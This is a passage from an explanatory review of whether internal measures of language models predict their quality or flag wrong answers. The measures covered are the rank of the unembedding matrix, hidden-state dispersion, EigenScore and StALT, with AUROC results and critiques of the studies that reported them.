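| Stronger weight decay | rises | depends on model size |
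| Higher learning rate | changes little | depends on model size |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of 0–1% | rises | rises |
| More training text | rises | falls |

In the last row, the higher rank could come from larger batches rather than more text. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those that saw more text also had larger batches.

They also measured the effective rank of the last hidden states across many texts, using the final token of each. The table shows how both ranks correlate with the loss on text like the training data. A negative number means that better models tend to have a higher rank.

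| Comparison | Unembedding matrix | Last hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Linear adjustment for model size and amount of text | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Adjustment for all training settings | −0.26 | −0.05 |

The same 108 models give strong correlations in opposite directions, depending on which rank we use. Both correlations mostly reflect differences in model size and training text. Adding either rank to a prediction based on model size, computation and amount of text explained at most 0.3% more of the variation in loss.

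The correlations stayed at −0.74 and 0.67 when the researchers used a standard scaling law to account for size and text. The linear adjustment for the same two factors nearly removed them, so the scaling law probably fitted these models poorly.

Adjusting for all training settings shows only that rank adds little for someone who already knows how a model was trained. Rank could still be informative to someone who doesn't know, but they could simply measure the model's loss.

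### Transfer, rounding and late decline

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the models on computer code. Loss on ordinary text predicted loss on code better than the rank of the unembedding matrix did. After fine-tuning on Python code or mathematical web pages, neither rank nor the original loss reliably predicted performance.

The rank of the hidden states was a somewhat better predictor in one test. After adjustment for the training settings, its correlation with the loss after fine-tuning was −0.68 for Python but only −0.31 for mathematical web pages.

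Rank was a better guide to how models performed after quantisation, which saves memory by rounding a model's parameters. Among the smallest models, those with a lower-rank unembedding matrix generally had a higher loss after rounding. Some with very low rank and weak weight decay had performed well before rounding, so their original loss did not predict this weakness. The pattern was inconsistent in the 75-million-parameter models.

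The loss of small Pythia models rises near the end of training, which earlier researchers had blamed on low rank. In Pythia-14M, the rank of the unembedding matrix drops sharply at about the same time. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model with almost the same configuration, except that it ran its attention and feed-forward blocks in sequence instead of in parallel. Neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated.

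The researchers also trained a version on 8 billion tokens in small batches. Its rank fell gradually to a low level, but its loss didn't rise, so low rank is not enough to cause the decline. It could still have contributed in Pythia-14M, where the drop was sudden and the model had seen about 300 billion tokens. The researchers conclude that low rank accompanies the decline without causing it, but acknowledge that they did not manipulate rank directly.

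All 108 models are tiny by current standards, so the results may not hold for large ones.

### Dispersion and perplexity

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion with a different measure, dispersion. This is the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors, or 1 minus their average cosine similarity, so high dispersion means low anisotropy.

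Researchers tested ten models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. For each model, they sorted 100,000 passages of 512 tokens into small groups by perplexity and measured the dispersion of the last hidden states in each group. The hidden states were more dispersed in groups that the model predicted better, whether the passages came from Wikipedia, news or medical papers. The researchers describe this link as strong.

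Across the depths tested in Llama 3.2 1B, the negative correlation was strongest in deep layers, and early layers showed no clear link. The link also appeared with the Vendi score, an effective count based on the entropy of a similarity matrix, so the link doesn't depend on averaging cosine distances.

These plots compare texts within one model, so they don't confirm the suggestion in the paper's abstract that models with greater dispersion have lower perplexity. The kind of text could also explain part of the pattern. For example, if the passages with the highest perplexity are mostly lists and tables, their hidden states may be similar because of their format.

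Dispersion also tracked accuracy within a model. Li, Li and colleagues assembled sets of 100 questions, varying the share that the model had answered correctly. The table shows the dispersion of the sets with the lowest and highest shares, for general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and reading questions (QuAIL).

| Instruction-tuned Llama model | MMLU, all wrong | MMLU, all right | QuAIL, all wrong | QuAIL, all right |
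|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| 3 billion | 0.092 | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.126 |
| 8 billion | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.066 | 0.089 |

Every model has higher dispersion on questions it got right than on questions it got wrong. But dispersion values aren't comparable between models. On QuAIL, the smallest model's dispersion on questions it got wrong is more than twice the largest model's on questions it got right.

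The researchers therefore describe dispersion as a way to rank examples by difficulty, whereas the ICLR 2026 abstract presents it as a way to predict accuracy in new domains. Dispersion can be used to estimate accuracy if someone first labels part of the data. When the researchers used 20% of MMLU to fit a curve and another 10% to choose its form, the estimates were off by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points. This is not clearly useful, because measuring accuracy on a random 20% of the 14,042 test questions would estimate overall accuracy with a standard error of about 0.9 points.

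### Choosing a model by its dispersion

To choose between models, Li, Li and colleagues switched from hidden states to the rows of the unembedding matrix, one per token. For mathematics, their "dispersion gap" is the average distance between the rows for digits plus the average distance between those rows and the rows for ordinary words. Computing it requires no input text.

The table shows the gap as a straight-line distance, with accuracy on a mathematics test in brackets. The distilled models learned from a stronger model's answers.

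| Qwen model size | General model | Mathematics model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.13 (35.0%) | 2.59 (49.8%) | 2.64 (83.9%) |
| 7 billion | 1.43 (49.8%) | 2.09 (55.4%) | 2.15 (92.8%) |
| 14 billion | 2.15 (55.6%) | not tested | 2.21 (93.9%) |

Within each size, the model with the larger gap is always more accurate. But the difference in gap is a poor guide to the difference in accuracy. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 34 points higher than the mathematics model, with a gap only 2% larger. The gap also fails to rank models correctly across sizes. The researchers report a rank correlation above 0.95 and a perfect ranking of nine models, but the correlation for the eight models in their table is only about 0.43.

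Vector length matters too. On a programming test, the straight-line gap correctly ranked two Llama 2 models and two versions specialised for code, but when the gap was measured by cosine distance, which ignores length, it was largest for the weakest model.

The researchers also measured the gap at 30 checkpoints of OLMo-7B and found rank correlations of 0.90 with mathematics scores and 0.95 with programming scores. These checkpoints all come from one training run, so the correlations have the same weakness as those between rank and accuracy during pretraining.

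They also suggest using dispersion to choose which vectors to store for a language model that looks up similar passages. In four GPT-2 models, the vectors after the last attention block were more dispersed than those after the last feed-forward block. Other researchers had already found that the attention vectors often work better for this purpose. This comparison covers only two positions, so it only modestly supports a general rule.

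### Pushing hidden states apart

The best evidence that dispersion affects prediction comes from experiments that change it during training. Li, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on Wikipedia text with an extra loss term that rewarded larger cosine distances between hidden states. In another version, the term rewarded smaller distances. The table shows perplexity on test data after 1,000 steps.

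| Learning rate | Ordinary training | Pushed apart | Squeezed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3 | 108.2 | 137.0 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7 | 93.6 | 124.2 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 101.7 |

Pushing the hidden states apart helped slightly at every learning rate, and least at the best one. It helped more when the researchers trained on both Wikipedia and Python code and only pushed the hidden states for Wikipedia text away from those for code. Perplexity then fell by 7–15% on Wikipedia and 6–9% on code.

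This is more direct evidence of causation than a correlation would be, but it covers only the start of training. The models' perplexity on Wikipedia was still above 80, so the extra term may have sped up early learning without improving the final model. The researchers also tried 11 strengths of the term and kept the one that worked best on validation data, which could account for some of the smaller gains.

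Squeezing hidden states together did much more harm than pushing them apart did good. A model needs different hidden states to make different predictions, so forcing them together can interfere with learning. The harm from squeezing doesn't show that an ordinary model would benefit from more dispersion.

### Eight models on three benchmarks

In the comparison of eight open models described earlier, Chakraborty and colleagues correlated benchmark scores with their internal measures, which also included the lowest entropy of the next-token probabilities. The correlations ranged from −0.75 to −0.32, and most were not statistically significant.

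The researchers take this to mean that benchmarks and internal measures capture different things. But with only eight models, an observed correlation of −0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.9 to 0.3. All the observed correlations are negative, so if there is any pattern, it is that higher-rank models did worse, the opposite of what RankMe would suggest.

Chakraborty and colleagues then designed two tasks around their measures. One involves continuing a pattern of symbols, and models with a lower effective rank and participation ratio did better on it. This is weak support for the measures, because the researchers tested the same eight models that had inspired the tasks. The paper is also inconsistent about a key example, describing Mistral-7B's hidden states as more spread out than Qwen-7B's in one place and as among the most compact in another.

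### How the findings fit together

A measure can predict accuracy among models trained with the same method but fail across models trained with different methods. Suppose three models trained with one method have ranks of 100, 110 and 120 and accuracies of 50%, 55% and 60%. Three models trained with another have ranks of 200, 210 and 220 and accuracies of 40%, 45% and 50%. The correlation between rank and accuracy is 1 within each method but −0.66 across all six models.

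This can explain why RankMe works within a method but fails on a mixed collection. It doesn't explain the results of Kulkarni and colleagues, whose models shared an architecture and training data. The type of training probably matters there. Image models like those Garrido and colleagues studied can fail by giving different pictures nearly the same vector, and several of the settings that Garrido and colleagues varied directly control this. A language model that gave different texts nearly the same vector would make nearly the same prediction after each of them, which its ordinary loss already penalises. Its rank can therefore vary for reasons less related to quality, such as batch size.

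Low perplexity also does not always go with high task scores. In the MMLU experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, dispersion rose from 0.080 to 0.140 as the share of correct answers went from none to all. The perplexity of the questions rose only from 4.42 to 4.53, so it was slightly worse for the questions the model got right. A measure that tracks perplexity may therefore predict task scores poorly, and vice versa.

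A model scores better on Diff-eRank when the token vectors within a text vary less, and better on dispersion when the last-token vectors of different texts vary more. As noted earlier, these two kinds of variety can change independently, so a model could improve on both measures.

Developers of image models turned to rank because they lacked a useful loss. For language models, the loss on new text measures prediction directly, and researchers can compare it between models that split text into the same tokens. An internal measure is worth adding only if it reveals something the loss does not. The result here that comes closest is from the smallest models, where a very low rank went with a vulnerability to damage from rounding that the ordinary loss did not show.

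## Do the measures separate right answers from wrong ones?

Several internal measures separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but simpler signals, such as the model's confidence or the length of its answer, often do as well or better.

### What a useful detector has to show

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

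A detector with a respectable AUROC can still make many mistakes. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the detector's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that flags 90 of the right answers catches only 37 of the wrong ones.

A language model assigns a probability to every token it generates, which provides a measure of confidence without extra computation. An internal measure is therefore worth computing only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than this confidence does, or improves the separation when combined with it. It also has to work among answers of similar length, because wrong answers are often longer and anything that grows with length can seem to detect errors. It must also work on new tasks, where nobody has yet labelled any answers.

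### Knowledge and reasoning profiles

Wang and colleagues profiled 24 benchmarks by running only the questions through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measuring attention entropy and hidden-state sparsity at every layer. They classified eight benchmarks as mainly tests of knowledge and sixteen as mainly tests of reasoning.

Sparsity did not separate the two groups. In the lowest layers, it was highest for a logic test, a test of common misconceptions and a test of physical common sense. The mathematics benchmarks were in the middle, and benchmarks from both groups had the lowest values. The difference between the groups was not significant, whether the questions kept their original endings (p = 0.19) or all ended with "Answer:" (p = 0.21).

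The pattern was even less clear for attention entropy. The researchers did not normalise it for length, so long reading passages alone could raise a benchmark's entropy, and they checked the effect of prompt length only on sparsity.

They found a clearer contrast when they trained a linear classifier to predict the correct option from the last token's hidden state, before the model had written anything. Unlike the other measures, the classifier needs labelled answers. It worked better on two knowledge benchmarks, SciQ and BioMixQA, than on two reasoning benchmarks, LogiQA and MathQA.

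At first, the two groups also had different prompt templates. Only the reasoning template included tags for thinking and for a final answer, which could have caused the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore ran all four benchmarks with both templates. Averaged over three models, accuracy was still higher on the knowledge benchmarks, so the choice between these two templates doesn't fully explain the contrast.

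The control can't show that the remaining contrast is between knowledge and reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the classifier beat the most common option by 69 percentage points on SciQ and 22 on BioMixQA, which test knowledge, and by 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA, which test reasoning. Only 4 points separate BioMixQA from LogiQA, and SciQ is easy for this model, which answers about 95% of its questions correctly. The contrast was sharper in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, where the classifier barely beat the most common option on either reasoning benchmark.

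### Fluctuations while the model answers

Wang and colleagues then compared right and wrong answers within a benchmark, using the same prompt template throughout. They sampled 101 evenly spaced positions from each answer and calculated how much attention entropy and sparsity fluctuated across those positions.

They report the differences as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random wrong answer fluctuates more than a random right one, minus the chance of the reverse. Adding 1 and halving the result gives the AUROC. The table shows these values for SciQ.

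| Layer | Fluctuation in attention entropy | Fluctuation in sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 14 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 22 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Entropy fluctuated significantly more in wrong answers than in right ones at layers 3 and 22 on SciQ, MathQA and LogiQA, and at layer 14 on MathQA and LogiQA. Sparsity did not consistently separate right answers from wrong ones. At layer 3 on SciQ, it fluctuated more in right answers, but the researchers used one-sided tests that could only detect greater fluctuation in wrong answers.

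SciQ has 1,000 questions, so if the model was about as accurate as usual, only 50 to 60 answers were wrong. An AUROC of 0.71 would then have a margin of error of about 0.08. The right and wrong answers belong to different questions, so the fluctuations might reflect how hard a question is rather than whether the answer is right. Comparing several answers to the same question would separate difficulty from correctness.

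As described earlier, entropy is averaged over heads, so it may fluctuate because the heads diverge from one another. Sparsity uses a fixed threshold of 0.01, so it may fluctuate because the vectors change in length.

Answer length could also explain part of the result. If a head spreads its weight evenly over a 100-token question and the answer so far, the standard deviation of its entropy is 0.20 nats over a 100-token answer and 0.44 nats over a 400-token one. Sampling 101 positions from each answer aligns answers of different lengths but doesn't remove this difference. If wrong answers are longer, their entropy will fluctuate more even if the head behaves the same way.

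### Attention entropy and confidence can move apart

Attention entropy rose over the course of the answers in all four models in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*. The table compares this rise with the rise expected from a head that spreads its weight evenly, given each model's average prompt and answer lengths. It also shows output entropy, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, for the first and last fifth of the answers. All entropies are in nats.

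| Model | Answer length in tokens | Rise in attention entropy | Rise with even attention | Output entropy, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 360 | 0.67 | 1.51 | 0.865, 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 133 | 0.57 | 1.46 | 0.508, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.528, 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 431 | 0.72 | 1.83 | 0.245, 0.500 |

The measured rise is 38% to 44% of the even-attention value in every model, so most of the difference between the models could come from the length of their answers.

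Attention entropy was also a poor guide to confidence. It rose in both the DeepSeek model and Gemma, even though DeepSeek's token predictions were almost certain by the end of its answers and Gemma's had become less certain. Low output entropy doesn't guarantee a true answer either, because a model can assign high probability to a misconception. The paper links these patterns to truthfulness mainly by comparing the four models, which doesn't test whether entropy can identify individual wrong answers.

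### EigenScore: comparing several answers

A detector can sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a spectral measure called EigenScore. The idea is that a model's answers will vary more when it has not learned the correct one.

EigenScore works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Take the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer.
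3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own coordinates.
4. Compute the ten-by-ten matrix of dot products between the vectors.
5. Add 0.001 to each eigenvalue of this matrix, take the logarithms and average them.

The small constant is needed because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The table shows the results when every vector has length 1, identical answers have identical vectors, and different answers have perpendicular vectors. The last column is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalue shares.

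| Ten answers | Nonzero eigenvalues | EigenScore | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 10 | −5.99 | 1 |
| Nine the same, one different | 9, 1 | −5.31 | 1.38 |
| Two answers, five times each | 5, 5 | −5.20 | 2 |
| All different | ten eigenvalues of 1 | 0.00 | 10 |

EigenScore rises almost as much when one answer differs from the rest as when the answers split evenly, because the logarithm makes the number of different answers matter more than how often each occurs. Effective rank distinguishes these cases better. EigenScore also rises when all the vectors get longer, so its values can't be compared between models.

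Chen and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions. The table shows AUROC for LLaMA-7B. Perplexity is based on the probabilities of one answer's tokens, and word overlap measures how similar the sampled answers are in wording.

| Questions | Perplexity | Word overlap | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
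| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

EigenScore clearly beat perplexity on CoQA and SQuAD, but comparing the words of several answers achieved about two-thirds to three-quarters of the same gain over perplexity. On TriviaQA, where most answers are only a word or two, perplexity did slightly better and needed only one answer.

These scores include the effect of clipping extreme activations, which added about one point on CoQA. The middle layers worked better than the first or last ones. Performance dropped when the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, exceeded 1.

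### How EigenScore compares now

To calculate an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are right. Chen and colleagues labeled the answers automatically by comparing each one with a reference answer, using either sentence vectors or ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences.

ROUGE-L penalises long answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris", the score is 0.2. With a common threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as wrong. A detector that responds only to length will then seem to detect errors.

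*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much the scoring method matters by scoring the same answers with ROUGE-L and with a language model as judge. When the judge replaced ROUGE-L, EigenScore's average AUROC fell from 0.763 to 0.686 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.817 to 0.656 for Mistral 7B. The judge's scores matched human judgments far better than ROUGE-L's did on 200 answers, although the researchers had deliberately included many on which the two methods disagreed.

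The paper's largest reported drop, 45.9% for perplexity, is somewhat misleading because it is calculated as a percentage of the lower score. Perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31% from the original value.

The next table shows average AUROC with the judge's labels when the prompt included five example answers. Semantic entropy is the entropy of sampled answers after they are grouped by meaning.

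| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |

Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than EigenScore did in both models. For Mistral, the average length of the answers also did better than EigenScore. Effective rank was barely better than the length of a single answer in either model.

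EigenScore also correlated strongly with length (0.83 in Llama and 0.89 in Mistral), as did effective rank (0.76 and 0.80). EigenScore uses one vector per answer, so length doesn't enter the formula directly. But length can still affect the score, because long answers that agree on the facts can end in many different ways, while one-word answers that agree are identical. These correlations don't prove that EigenScore detects only length. Comparing questions whose answers have similar lengths would test this better.

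EigenScore is still a common point of comparison, but not every study includes it. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes EigenScore, but its main experiments use answer probability, semantic entropy and a trained classifier instead.

### Movement of hidden states in reasoning models

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, scored single answers by how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next. Their measure, StALT, takes a weighted average of these distances across layers, then averages the result over the answer. The weights are a softmax over how far each layer moves the token's hidden state. A higher score is meant to indicate a right answer.

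In practice, StALT often uses only one layer per token. If two layers move the hidden state by 60 and 50, softmax gives them weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005. In three Qwen3 models, putting all the weight on the highest-weighted layer left the AUROC on a mathematics test unchanged to four decimal places.

The researchers tested seven models on mathematics, graduate-level science and general academic questions. The table averages their AUROC scores over five sets of questions. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering.

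| Signal | Three Qwen3 reasoning models | Two other reasoning models | Two non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token probability | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Output entropy | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Number of tokens | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| StALT | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

In the Qwen3 models, StALT separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better than the model's confidence did, and slightly better than the number of tokens. These models are the most favourable test for StALT, because the researchers first noticed the pattern in a smaller Qwen3 model. In the other reasoning models, the number of tokens worked much better than StALT, and in the non-reasoning models StALT was close to chance.

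The paper probably understates how well the perplexity baseline performs. Perplexity's scores are below 0.5 in all the Qwen3 results and are almost exactly 1 minus the scores for maximum token probability. This suggests that perplexity had the wrong sign and would otherwise have done about as well as maximum probability.

Furuya and Tanimura also controlled for length by grouping Qwen3-4B's answers to the MATH-500 problems by number of tokens. StALT still predicted correctness within the groups, so it was not just measuring length there. But this check covers only one model and one set of problems, on which the number of tokens had a slightly higher AUROC overall than StALT (0.71 compared with 0.69). Comparing a predictor that uses confidence and length with one that also uses StALT would show how much StALT adds.

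### Transfer to new tasks and models

Detectors that work on one task can fail on another. *The Illusion of Progress* tested effective rank on Mistral using prompts without examples. The AUROC was 0.678 on questions from Google searches but only 0.511 on SQuAD. StALT's AUROC for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 0.59 on school mathematics but 0.41 on non-science subjects, where higher scores therefore tended to go with wrong answers.

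Methods based on the text of the answers also work better on some benchmarks than on others. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 for semantic entropy on one benchmark and 0.54 on another, both for Llama 3.2 1B.

AUROC only measures how well a detector ranks answers within a task. A detector with a good AUROC on each task may still not transfer, because its typical score can differ between tasks and one threshold may not suit them all. When Furuya and Tanimura turned on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, which makes it reason at length before answering, accuracy rose on both mathematics and graduate-level science questions. But the average StALT score rose on the mathematics questions and fell on the science ones.

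Further training can shift the scores too. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to mathematics problems slightly raised its accuracy on those problems but steadily lowered its StALT. A threshold chosen before fine-tuning would flag more answers as suspicious, even though the model got more of the problems right.
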